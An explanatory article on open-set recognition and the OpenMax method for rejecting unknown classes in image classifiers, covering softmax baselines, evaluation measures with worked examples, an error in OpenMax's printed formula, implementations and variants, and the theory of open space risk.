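# Few-shot out-of-distribution detection and the OpenMax approach to open-set recognition

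## The task of rejecting classes a model was never taught

Open-set recognition is the problem of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. An ordinary image classifier learns from labelled examples of each class on its list, then assigns every picture to one of those classes, even if the picture shows something else. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a self-driving car, which may make unsafe decisions if it has to label every object as one of its training categories.

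Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in 2013. OpenMax was the first method for it based on deep neural networks. Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult released it as a preprint in 2015 and presented it at a conference in 2016. OpenMax adds an "unknown" output to a network after training. Later research tries to make models able to reject unknown classes when they have only a handful of labelled pictures of each known class, sometimes just one.

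### How softmax closes the list of classes

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of $C$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier for the ten digits receives a handwritten capital B. In this invented example, its logits are 4 for the digit 8, 2 for 3, 1 for 6 and 0 for each of the other seven digits. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and seven ones, which add up to 71.7. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 76% for 8, 10% for 3, 4% for 6 and about 1.4% for each remaining digit. These ten probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves none for "this is not a digit", so the classifier outputs 8.

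Softmax also discards information that might have helped, which is how strongly the network responded to the ten digits overall. If every logit in the example were 4 lower, the probabilities would be the same, because the factor $e^{-4}$ cancels. The output depends only on how far the 8 is ahead of the other digits.

Real networks behave much like the invented one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on handwritten digits and then tested it on other inputs. The average probability of the predicted digit was 86% on handwritten characters from other alphabets, 92% on printed letters and 91% on random noise. They attribute this to the exponential function, which grows so fast that it turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

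### Three tasks and one hard example

Vaze and colleagues define open-set recognition as a task in which a model is trained on a set of known classes and tested on inputs that may come from those classes or from unseen ones. For each test input, the model returns a probability distribution over the known classes and a score for whether the input belongs to any of them.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection only requires a model to decide whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Standard few-shot classification requires only a class label, but the model has to work it out from very few examples per class.

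Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, explain the differences using a model that has labelled pictures of two dog breeds, pugs and Newfoundlands. In a variation on their example, the model receives pictures of a beagle, a car and a blurred pug. The beagle and the car show a semantic shift, meaning that the category is new. The blurred pug shows a covariate shift, in which the image has changed but the category has not.

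| Task | Beagle | Car | Blurred pug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | no correct answer available | no correct answer available | "pug" |
| Open-set recognition | reject | reject | "pug" |
| OOD detection, if only new categories count | reject | reject | accept |
| OOD detection, if any shift counts | reject | reject | reject |

The last two rows differ because researchers disagree about what OOD detection covers. Vaze and colleagues include every kind of distribution shift, even changes in low-level image features, and use "open-set recognition" only for new categories. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark suite for both tasks, argues that the relevant distribution in image classification is the distribution of labels. On this view, a detector should accept the blurred pug, and the two tasks differ only in how researchers test them.

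Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are usually tested differently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) explains that open-set researchers usually train on some classes of a dataset and hold out the rest as unknowns, while OOD researchers usually train on a whole dataset and take the unknowns from a different one. OOD researchers also tend to score detection without considering whether the model labelled the accepted inputs correctly. Methods still carry over fairly well between the tasks. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran leading methods from each field on both tasks and found a strong correlation between the methods' results on the two.

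Classification with a reject option is an older task that looks similar. The classifier declines to answer when its confidence is low, for instance on a dog in deep shadow that could be either of two breeds. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) warn against confusing this with open-set recognition, because the reject option still assumes that the input belongs to one of the classes the model was taught.

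### Known, negative and unknown classes

Known classes are those the model should recognise and for which it has labelled examples. Unknown classes appear only at test time, and the model should reject them. The model should also reject negative classes, which many papers call "known unknowns", but examples of these are available during training or tuning.

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) used all three kinds in one experiment. The known classes were the ten digits, the negative classes were Latin letters, and the unknowns included characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Negatives can be used to train an eleventh output for "something else", similar to the one many object detectors have. This works only to the extent that the negatives resemble the unknowns that appear later. When Dhamija and colleagues used small colour photographs as negatives,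 the digit network did not become robust to letters, though training on letters did protect it against the photographs. They attributed this to letters looking much more like digits than the photographs do.

A good result on negative classes can therefore overstate how well a method rejects unknown ones. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) trained networks on some hunting-dog breeds, used other hunting dogs as negatives, and kept other four-legged animals as unknowns. They measured separation by AUROC, a score explained below on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. A network that never saw the negatives scored 70% on them and 77% on the unknowns, as expected, since the negatives look more like the known breeds. A second network, trained to spread its probability evenly on negative examples, scored 92% on new pictures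 of the negative breeds but only 82% on the unknowns.

Unknowns also vary in how closely they resemble the known classes, from near unknowns like the beagle to far ones like the car. Yang and colleagues call a dataset near if it differs from the training data only in category, and far if it also differs clearly in style. For a network trained on ten classes of everyday objects and animals, another collection of object photographs is near, and handwritten digits or surface textures are far.

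Vaze and colleagues instead grade unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. For birds, they compared annotated features such as bill shape and breast colour. The same network scored an AUROC of 88.3% on the easier unknown species and 79.3% on the harder ones. On a much larger dataset, raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the score by only about 0.6 points, which suggests that similarity to the known classes matters far more than the number of unknown ones.

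### The few-shot version

Researchers describe a few-shot problem as an N-way K-shot task, with N known classes and K labelled examples of each. A 5-way 1-shot task, for example, has five labelled pictures. The labelled examples form the support set, and the inputs to classify form the query set. *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (2025) describes the open-set version with three sets: the support set, queries from the known classes, and queries from classes outside the support set. The model has to classify the known queries and detect the unknown ones.

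In the common training scheme, a model first trains on a long series of small artificial tasks, called episodes, and none of the classes in the final test appear in the training data. *Few-Shot Video Recognition via Hierarchical Metric Learning* (2026) still follows this scheme, with video clips instead of pictures. Kvinge and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 episodes, each with five labelled images from each of five classes, 40 queries from those known classes and 40 from unknown ones.

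In this setting, whether a class is unknown depends on the task. If someone adds a few labelled beagles to the support set, the beagle becomes a known class for that task, but it may be unknown again in the next. Kvinge and colleagues give this as one reason to treat few-shot rejection as a separate problem from OOD detection, which defines outliers relative to a whole training set.

### Two baseline scores

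The simplest way to reject inputs is to take a number the network already computes and set a threshold $\theta$. The model accepts the input if the number is at least $\theta$ and rejects it otherwise. Two such numbers serve as the standard baselines:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x), \qquad s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_c \, z_c(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax score. A threshold on this score can work as long as known inputs tend to score higher than unknown ones. The printed letters scored 92%, but real digits scored higher still, and the AUROC for digits against those letters was 85%.

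Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit score in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because softmax can split probability among similar classes when a classifier has many of them. For example, the digit network from earlier might see a sloppy digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and give each of those a logit of 10 and the rest 0. The top softmax probability is then 50%, below the 76% for the letter B, so a threshold on the softmax score would reject the real digit before the letter. The maximum logit is 10 for the digit and 4 for the letter, so a threshold on that score would reject the letter first.

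How much the maximum logit improves on softmax depends on the classes. With ten fairly distinct classes, Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference in average AUROC (90.1% against 90.2%). The maximum logit raised average AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% with the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, and from 76.0% to 85.8% with 365 kinds of scene. On one sort of random noise, however, the ImageNet network did better with softmax (89% against 79%).

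The evidence that unknown inputs have lower logits is mostly empirical. In Dhamija and colleagues' digit experiment, the feature vector from which the network computes its logits had an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for unknown characters. Shorter feature vectors tend to give smaller logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a related pattern, in which unknown inputs have a lower top logit and higher logits for the other classes, making the distribution flatter. These are tendencies that ordinary training does not guarantee for a given unknown class.

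### Measuring rejection

Below are ten invented test inputs for the dog classifier, with the maximum softmax score of each. Six belong to known classes and four do not, and the classifier mislabelled two of the known dogs.

| True class | Predicted class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pug | Pug | 0.98 |
| Pug | Pug | 0.95 |
| Pug | Newfoundland (wrong) | 0.93 |
| Beagle (unknown) | Pug | 0.90 |
| Newfoundland | Newfoundland | 0.88 |
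| Newfoundland | Newfoundland | 0.79 |
| Beagle (unknown) | Pug | 0.74 |
| Newfoundland | Pug (wrong) | 0.65 |
| Car (unknown) | Newfoundland | 0.62 |
| Car (unknown) | Newfoundland | 0.55 |

**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate (here, the share of known inputs accepted) against the false-positive rate (the share of unknown inputs accepted) as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The three highest-scoring pugs each outscore all four unknowns, which accounts for 12 pairs. The Newfoundlands at 0.88 and 0.79 outscore three unknowns each, and the one at 0.65 outscores two. The known input therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 83%.

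This calculation did not use the predicted classes, so the AUROC would still be 83% if the classifier had mislabelled every dog but given the same scores.

**The false-positive rate at 95% true positives** is the share of unknown inputs the model accepts when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of known inputs. Lower is better. With only six known inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all six, so the threshold drops to 0.65. The model then accepts both beagles and rejects both cars, so the rate is 50%. Mislabelled dogs don't affect this measure either.

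**The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve**, which Dhamija and colleagues adapted from face recognition, does take the labels into account. Its horizontal axis is again the share of unknown inputs accepted, and its vertical axis is the share of known inputs that the model both accepts and classifies correctly. At a threshold of 0.75, one unknown in four passes (the beagle, at 0.90), so the horizontal value is 25%. Five of the six known dogs pass, but only four count because the model labels the pug as a Newfoundland. The OSCR point is therefore 25% and 67%, while the ordinary curve behind AUROC has 25% and 83%. At the lowest threshold the model accepts everything, so the height of the OSCR curve equals the accuracy on known classes, here also 67%.

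*OpenAUC* (2022) condenses this into one number, the probability that a random known input is correctly classified and ranks above a random unknown one. The six winning pairs that involve the two mislabelled dogs no longer count, which leaves 14 of 24 pairs, or 58%.

**The F-measure** also requires a fixed threshold. It combines precision, the share of the known-class labels given out that are correct, with recall, the share of known inputs that receive their correct label:

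$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

At a threshold of 0.75, the dog classifier assigns six labels, four of them correct, so $P = 4/6$. Four of the six known dogs get their correct label, so $R = 4/6$ and $F$ is 67%. Accepting a beagle lowers precision, and rejecting a pug lowers recall. $F$ does not include correct rejections, so correctly rejecting a hundred more cars would leave it unchanged.

Researchers disagree about which of these measures to trust most, and OpenMax's standing depends on the answer. The choice of threshold can matter just as much. Dhamija and colleagues applied the maximum softmax score to their digit network, with Devanagari characters as the unknowns. When the threshold let through 10% of those characters, the network accepted and correctly classified 90% of the digits. When a stricter threshold let through only 1% of the characters, the share of digits fell to 8%.

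## How OpenMax changes a classifier's scores

Both baseline scores reduce an input's logits to a single number, but OpenMax uses all of them. It compares a new input's logits with those the network usually produces for the class it is about to predict. The further apart they are, the more of that class's logit OpenMax moves to an extra output for "unknown". OpenMax replaces only the final softmax step, so the network needs no retraining.

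*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) presents OpenMax as two algorithms. The first runs once, after training, and measures how far each class's examples are from that class's average. The second runs on every test input.

### Calibration

OpenMax measures distance between activation vectors, which in the original paper are the logits, so a network with 1,000 known classes represents each picture as 1,000 numbers. Bendale and Boult use the logits because they carry information about related classes as well as the predicted one. For example, a picture of a hammerhead shark also produces high logits for great white sharks, whales and large fish, and low ones for baseballs. They hypothesise that this pattern is fairly consistent within most classes, so its average can serve as a template for the class.

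For each class, the first algorithm averages the activation vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly, which gives the class's mean activation vector, $\mu_c$. It then measures the distance from each of those vectors to $\mu_c$ and fits a Weibull distribution to the $\eta$ largest distances, where $\eta$ is the tail size.

In an example from the documentation that Bendale and Boult released with their code, one ImageNet class has 1,300 training images, of which the network classified 1,224 correctly. With a tail size of 20, the fit uses only the 20 correctly classified images furthest from the mean, or 1.6% of them. The other 1,204 affect the result only through the mean.

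The reason for using the largest distances is that OpenMax has to judge whether a new distance is unusually large, and the choice of a Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. The distribution function is

$$F(d) = 1 - e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\kappa$ the shape. $F$ is 0 at the mean and approaches 1 as the distance grows. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = 2$, it is 0.22 at a distance of 1, 0.63 at 2, 0.89 at 3 and 0.98 at 4. A larger $\kappa$ makes the rise more abrupt. With $\kappa = 10$, $F$ is only 0.001 at a distance of 1, still 0.63 at 2, and practically 1 at 3. The fit also returns a shift $\tau$. If it is not zero, $d - \tau$ takes the place of $d$, and $F$ is 0 for any distance below $\tau$.

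OpenMax treats $F(d)$ as the probability that an input is an outlier for the class. Each class has its own $\lambda$, $\kappa$ and $\tau$ because activation vectors are more spread out in some classes than in others, so a single cut-off distance would not suit all of them. Bendale and Boult used $F$ to adjust the logits gradually. They considered rejecting any input whose $F$ exceeds a threshold, but decided against it because the right threshold depends on classes that nobody has seen yet.

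### Revising the logits

The second algorithm applies the steps below to the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of a test input. Step 3 uses the rule that Bendale and Boult describe in their text, which differs from their printed formula.

1. Rank the classes by logit, from highest to lowest.
2. For each of the top $\alpha$ classes, measure the distance from the input's activation vector to the class mean, and compute $F$ with that class's own parameters.
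3. Work out what share of each logit to keep. For the class $c$ in place $i$, this is $\omega_c = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha} F_c(d_c)$. Classes below the top $\alpha$ keep everything, so their $\omega_c$ is 1.
4. Multiply each logit by its share: $\hat z_c = \omega_c z_c$.
5. Add up the amounts removed and make the total the logit of the unknown output: $\hat z_0 = \sum_c (1 - \omega_c) z_c$.
6. Apply softmax to all $C + 1$ revised logits.
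7. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

The fraction in step 3 is a rank weight. With $\alpha = 3$, the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the top class can lose up to two thirds of its logit, the second up to one third, and the third nothing. Bendale and Boult give lower-ranked classes smaller weights because they expect $F$ to be meaningful only for the few highest-ranked classes. A typical picture of a pug should lie close to the pug mean, but there is no reason for it to lie close to the Newfoundland mean.

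Step 7 has two conditions because distance alone doesn't identify every unknown input. An unfamiliar species of shark may produce a pattern of logits similar to a familiar one's but weaker, and lie too close to the familiar shark's mean for OpenMax to reject it on distance. Its highest probability may still fall below $\varepsilon$, in which case OpenMax rejects it under the second condition. The maximum softmax baseline uses the same kind of threshold, but OpenMax applies it to the revised probabilities.

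In the original experiments, Bendale and Boult used AlexNet, an early deep image classifier that processes ten crops of each picture and produces 1,000 logits for each crop. They computed a separate mean and Weibull fit for every combination of class and crop, ran the procedure above on each crop, and averaged the ten sets of probabilities before applying $\varepsilon$.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a network has three known classes, A, B and C, whose mean activation vectors are (9, 4, 2), (4, 9, 2) and (2, 4, 9). Here $\alpha$ is 3, distances are Euclidean, and every class has the same Weibull parameters, $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = 2$, with no shift.

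The first input has logits (9, 4, 2), which is the mean of class A. The second has logits (7, 2, 0), each 2 lower than the first input's. Subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so both inputs get a probability of 0.992 for class A, and no threshold on that probability can separate them.

| | Input (9, 4, 2) | Input (7, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the mean of A | 0 | 3.46 |
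| $F$ for A | 0 | 0.95 |
| Share of A's logit kept | 1 | 0.37 |
| Distance to the mean of B | 7.07 | 7.87 |
| $F$ for B | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Share of B's logit kept | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Revised logits of A, B and C | 9, 2.67, 2 | 2.57, 1.33, 0 |
| Logit of "unknown" | 1.33 | 5.10 |
| Probability of A | 0.997 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "unknown" | 0.0005 | 0.90 |

For the second input, the distance to the mean of A is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} = 3.46$, so $F = 1 - e^{-3} = 0.95$. Class A has a rank weight of 2/3 and loses $2/3 \times 0.95 = 63\%$ of its logit, or 4.43 out of 7. Class B loses a third of its logit, or 0.67. The unknown logit is the sum of these losses, 5.10, which is far above the remaining logit of any known class. OpenMax therefore rejects the second input and accepts the first. Each input's logits still add up to the same total (15 for the first and 9 for the second), since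 OpenMax only redistributes them.

A threshold on the maximum logit, such as 8, would also have separated these two inputs. The two methods give different results for a third input, (11, 6, 4), which the maximum logit score ranks as the most certain of the three. OpenMax rejects any unusual response, including an unusually strong one, and it gives this input a 0.98 probability of being unknown because the input is just as far from the mean of A as (7, 2, 0) is.

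This matters for fooling images, which are artificial pictures that people cannot recognise but a network classifies very confidently. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, softmax gave such an image a probability of 1.0 for "baseball", and OpenMax lowered it to 0.00. They argue that generating a fooling image raises the logit of one class, or lowers those of the others, without reproducing the pattern of scores across related classes that a real baseball would produce.

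OpenMax can also make a classifier more confident. In the first column, the probability of A rose from 0.992 to 0.997 because OpenMax reduced the logit of its nearest rival, B. This is desirable for a known input, but it can also happen with an unknown one. In their supplementary material, Bendale and Boult show a picture of a subway train, which was not among the known classes. Softmax labelled it a streetcar with a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax gave the same label with a probability of 0.64.

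OpenMax can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Softmax correctly labelled one picture as a police van with a probability of 0.65, but OpenMax changed the label to "ambulance". Softmax also gave the correct class a probability of 0.9991 for a picture of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, but OpenMax rejected the picture as unknown.

### What the other classes contribute

In the worked example, class B loses a third of its logit even for the first input, which is as typical of class A as an input can be. Such an input is far from the mean of B, so $F$ for B is almost 1. With three classes this does little harm, but with more classes the contributions to the unknown logit can add up to a large amount.

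Suppose a network has ten classes and $\alpha$ is 10. An input lies exactly at the mean of its own class and far from the other nine means. Its logit is 9 for its own class and 4 for each of the others. The rank weights of those nine classes run from 0.8 down to 0 and add up to 3.6, so OpenMax moves $4 \times 3.6 = 14.4$ from their logits to the unknown output. This exceeds the correct class's logit of 9, so OpenMax rejects the input even though it is as typical of its class as possible.

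OpenMax therefore works only if the classes ranked second and below have small logits, or mean activation vectors close enough to the input's to keep $F$ low. Bendale and Boult's account of related classes makes the second condition plausible on ImageNet, where the runners-up for a hammerhead are mostly other sharks and large fish with similar activation vectors. But this similarity also limits what OpenMax can reject. If a known hammerhead lies close to the mean of the great white shark, an unknown shark may too. Consistent with this, Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax is unlikely to reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones.

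OpenMax also behaves oddly when a logit is negative. Multiplying a logit of −3 by 2/3 raises it to −2, and the unknown logit falls by 1 to keep the total constant. So when an input is far from the mean of a class with a negative logit, OpenMax raises that class's score and lowers the score for "unknown". This is unlikely to matter much when the top ten of 1,000 classes all have positive logits, but in a network with only a few classes, the second or third highest logit can easily be negative.

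### The formula in the paper

Anyone who programs OpenMax from the printed algorithm will get a method that does roughly the opposite of what Bendale and Boult describe. Their text bases rejection on the Weibull distribution function of the distance between the input and the class mean, which is $F$. Line 3 of their second algorithm reads instead

$$\omega_{s(i)}(x) = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, e^{-\left(\frac{\lVert x - \tau_{s(i)} \rVert}{\lambda_{s(i)}}\right)^{\kappa_{s(i)}}}$$

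where $s(i)$ is the class in place $i$. The norm in this formula contains the shift $\tau$ but no class mean, so a reader has to take it as the shifted distance. The more serious problem is the exponential. The function $F$ is one minus this exponential, so the printed formula has $1 - F$ where the text requires $F$. The exponential is 1 at the class mean and falls towards 0 with distance, which means that a class loses most of its logit when the input fits it best.

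In the worked example, OpenMax would reduce the top logit of the input at the mean of A by two thirds, from 9 to 3, and set the unknown logit to 6. It would then reject the input, with a probability of 0.83 for "unknown". For the outlier (7, 2, 0), the exponential is only 0.05, so class A would keep 97% of its logit and OpenMax would accept the outlier as A with a probability of 0.989.

The slip may have come from using $\omega$ for two things. Without the rank weight, the printed expression is $F$, the probability that the input is an outlier, but the next lines of the algorithm use $\omega$ as the share of the logit to keep. Changing those lines to treat $\omega$ as the share to remove would not repair the algorithm, because it starts by setting $\omega$ to 1 for every class, so all the classes outside the top $\alpha$ would lose their whole logit. The confusion also affects the paper's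 proof that OpenMax limits open space risk, the risk of labelling inputs far from any training example as known. In the proof, the share removed, $1 - \omega$, falls as distance grows, which agrees with the printed formula but contradicts the text.

The rank weights cause a separate problem when $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha = 1$, the only rank weight is $(1-1)/1 = 0$, so OpenMax leaves every logit unchanged. The unknown output gets a fixed logit of 0 and can have the highest score only if the logits of all known classes are negative.

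With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 1/2 and 0. Even when $F$ is 1, the leading class passes only half of its logit to "unknown", so if that logit is positive, "unknown" can at most tie with the leading class. For the input (7, 2, 0), class A would keep 3.67 and "unknown" would receive 3.33. Their probabilities would be 0.52 and 0.37, so OpenMax would accept the input unless $\varepsilon$ was higher than 0.52. With $\alpha = 10$, the leading class can lose up to 90% of its logit, which largely removes the problem.

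### What the published version and the code use

Bendale and Boult left all of this uncorrected in the 2016 conference version, which has the same formula, rank weights and description in the text.

Bendale and Boult's university, UCCS, announced that the code would be released in July 2016. Code built on that release follows the paper's text. Mehadi Hassen and Philip Chan's GitHub implementation, written for their own method, *OpenNet*, uses Bendale and Boult's Weibull library, libMR. It multiplies the library's outlier score by a rank weight and subtracts the product from 1, as in step 3 above. In a GitHub discussion of another copy of the OpenMax code, a user quotes a line with the same structure. Bendale and Boult's own program therefore very likely also used $F$, and their reported results very likely come from the method in the text.

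Hassen and Chan's code also uses different rank weights, $(\alpha + 1 - i)/\alpha$ instead of $(\alpha - i)/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 3$, these are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The leading class can lose its entire logit, even with $\alpha = 1$, so both problems with small $\alpha$ disappear. The table compares the possible rules on the worked example.

| Rule | Input (9, 4, 2) | Input (7, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
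| Softmax | A, 0.992 | A, 0.992 |
| $F$ with rank weights 2/3, 1/3, 0 | A, 0.997 | unknown, 0.90 |
| Formula as printed | unknown, 0.83 | A, 0.989 |
| $F$ with rank weights 1, 2/3, 1/3 | A, 0.996 | unknown, 0.999 |

Other programmers have noticed the discrepancy. Ryan Sfeila, who wrote the PyPI package *MeROS*, departed from the paper's second algorithm because of what he calls "apparent inconsistencies/errors/typos" in the available versions. He kept the printed rank weights but started from the Weibull distribution function. Two programs called OpenMax can therefore produce different outputs on the same network, so a comparison that reports a poor result for OpenMax with a small $\alpha$ should specify which weights were used.

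### Tail size, rank count and distance

OpenMax has three settings: the tail size $\eta$, the rank count $\alpha$ and the threshold $\varepsilon$. Bendale and Boult recommend trying combinations on a set of training images plus a sample of images from outside the known classes, and keeping the combination with the best F-measure. Tuning therefore requires negative classes, even though calibration uses only known ones. Bendale and Boult say the tuning is meant to set the overall sensitivity, since nobody can tune a method on every class it might encounter.

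For AlexNet, Bendale and Boult settled on $\eta = 20$ and $\alpha = 10$. Their supplementary material shows what happened when they changed these settings.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested tail sizes from 10 to 50. Larger tails made OpenMax reject more unknown images and more fooling images, but also more images of known classes. Beyond 20, the added errors on known classes outweighed the gains, and the F-measure fell. One likely reason is that a larger tail includes examples closer to the class mean, so the fitted curve starts to rise at shorter distances and more ordinary inputs count as outliers. The best tail size therefore depends on how many training examples a class has, because a tail of 20 includes only the most distant examples in a class with 1,224 correctly classified images but would include every example in a class with 20.

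Lowering $\alpha$ from 10 to 5 reduced the F-measure, and raising it above 10 brought almost no gain. Bendale and Boult suggest that classes further down the ranking have logits too small to make a difference. The rank weights may also contribute. Under the printed weights, raising $\alpha$ from 5 to 10 brings in five more classes and also increases the largest possible loss for the leading class from 80% to 90%, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

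OpenMax can also measure distance in several ways. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance used in the worked example. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so the cosine distance between (9, 4, 2) and (90, 40, 20) is 0. Bendale and Boult point out that cosine distance alone therefore cannot confine a class to a limited region around its mean. They used a weighted combination of Euclidean and cosine distance, which did slightly better than either alone. OpenMax beat softmax with a threshold under all three distances, so the choice does not seem critical. Hassen and Chan's code computes the combination by dividing the Euclidean distance by 200 and adding the cosine distance.

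Raising the threshold $\varepsilon$ rejects more unknown inputs but also more known ones. A given value is stricter for OpenMax than for softmax, because OpenMax assigns part of the total probability to the unknown output and leaves less for the known classes. A threshold tuned for one method should therefore not be reused for the other.

Later software has different defaults. torchosr's *Models module* uses a tail of 20, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 and an $\alpha$ of 2. With $\alpha$ that low, the choice of rank weights determines whether "unknown" can get the highest score. The OpenMax class in pytorch-ood, a library of OOD detectors, uses a tail of 25 and an $\alpha$ of 10. It returns the activation of the unknown output as an outlier score instead of accepting or rejecting the input, which suits measures like AUROC that need only a ranking of inputs.

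### Variants

Several later methods keep the general idea of OpenMax and change one part of it.

The original OpenMax trains the network without unknown examples and constructs the unknown logit from what it subtracts from the known classes' scores. Generative OpenMax adds synthetic unknowns to the training. It first trains an image generator and uses it to produce mixtures of the known classes, then trains the classifier with these images as an additional class before applying the OpenMax step. The synthetic images serve as negative classes, so they should help most with unknowns that look like blends of known classes.

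MetaMax fits each class's Weibull distribution to non-match scores instead of distances from mean activation vectors. Non-match scores are the logits an input receives for all classes other than its own, and MetaMax uses only the largest of them. It therefore doesn't need to compute and store a mean for every class or choose a distance measure.

Sfeila's MeROS package changes OpenMax in two ways. It can represent a class by several centres instead of one mean, an extension that Bendale and Boult proposed for objects that appear in different contexts. It also penalises inputs that are unusually close to a centre, on the argument that members of a class tend to lie at a characteristic distance from it. It does this by comparing $F$ at the input's distance with $F$ at the mirror-image distance on the other side of the distribution's median. In the worked example, this would make OpenMax reject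 the input at the exact mean of A, with a probability of 0.95 for "unknown". With hundreds of logits, though, practically no real picture lies at the exact mean. Sfeila reports that the changes helped in one audio recognition task.

The VAST package, which Ecosyste.ms lists as including OpenMax and a new version of libMR, adds a distance multiplier. The program multiplies the training distances by this constant before fitting the Weibull distribution, but leaves the test distances unchanged. A multiplier above 1 makes OpenMax less likely to reject an input as unknown. Doubling the training distances in the worked example would double $\lambda$ from 2 to 4 and lower $F$ for the outlier (7, 2, 0) from 0.95 to 0.53. OpenMax would then assign the outlier to class A, with a probability of 0.77 against 0.19 for "unknown".

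## The theoretical case for OpenMax, premise by premise

Bendale and Boult support OpenMax with a theorem as well as experiments. According to the theorem, a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk, roughly the risk of giving a known label to inputs far from every training example. The proof builds on earlier definitions by Scheirer, Boult and others, and the Weibull fit builds on extreme value statistics.

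### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, started from the support vector machine, a classifier that in its simplest form separates two classes with a plane. It labels everything on one side as "dog", however far it is from the nearest training picture of a dog. They argue that there is no good reason to prefer one label to another far from the training data, so all labels, known and unknown, should count as equally likely there. A classifier's risk should therefore grow with the amount of this open space it labels as known.

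For a single class, let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the open space and $S_o$ a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples. The open space risk is

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

or the share of the labelled region that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues offer this as one possible definition and do not fix how far "far" is. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, use a more exact version, in which $\mathcal{O}$ is what remains of $S_o$ after removing a ball of radius $r$ around each training example. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, identifies the definition of $\mathcal{O}$ as the main difficulty in applying the theory.

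In an invented example with one feature, the dogs in the training set have values spread closely between 4 and 6, and $r$ is 1, so everything outside 3 to 7 is open space. $S_o$ runs from −10 to 10. A classifier that labels everything above 2 as a dog covers a length of 8, of which 4 is open space, so its risk is 4/8, or 50%. If $S_o$ runs from −100 to 100 instead, the risk rises to 94/98, or 96%. A classifier that labels only the values from 2 to 8 as dogs has a risk of 2/6, or 33%, however large $S_o$ is.

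A classifier could avoid this risk by rejecting nearly everything. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising $R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$, where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight.

### Compact abating probability and meta-recognition

Scheirer and colleagues' own method added a second plane parallel to the first and classified only the slab between them as "dog". The slab is smaller than half the space but, as Geng and colleagues note, still infinite.

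Scheirer, Jain and Boult removed this problem in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014) with the compact abating probability, a model in which the probability of belonging to a class falls ("abates") as a point moves away from the known data. If the probability falls in every direction, a threshold on it confines the class to a limited region. They applied the idea in a two-stage support vector machine. The first stage rejects an input if its estimated probability of belonging to the class is below a threshold, which they set at 0.001. The second uses Weibull distributions to estimate how well the input fits the class and how poorly it fits the others.

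The Weibull distributions came from meta-recognition, which Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues define in *Meta-Recognition* (2010) as using a recognition system's scores to predict whether its answer is right. For instance, a face recogniser compares a photograph with thousands of stored faces, at most one of which belongs to the right person. *Robust Fusion* (2010) proposes that the highest scores among the wrong faces follow extreme value theory. If the best score is an outlier compared with these scores, it probably belongs to the right person.

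Meta-recognition fits an extreme-value distribution to the highest scores of wrong answers, while OpenMax fits one to the distances of correctly classified training examples from their class mean. The evidence from meta-recognition therefore does not automatically carry over to OpenMax. Bendale and Boult give two reasons for not using a network's scores directly. Fooling images can score high for a class without being near that class's training data, and softmax has already rescaled the final probabilities.

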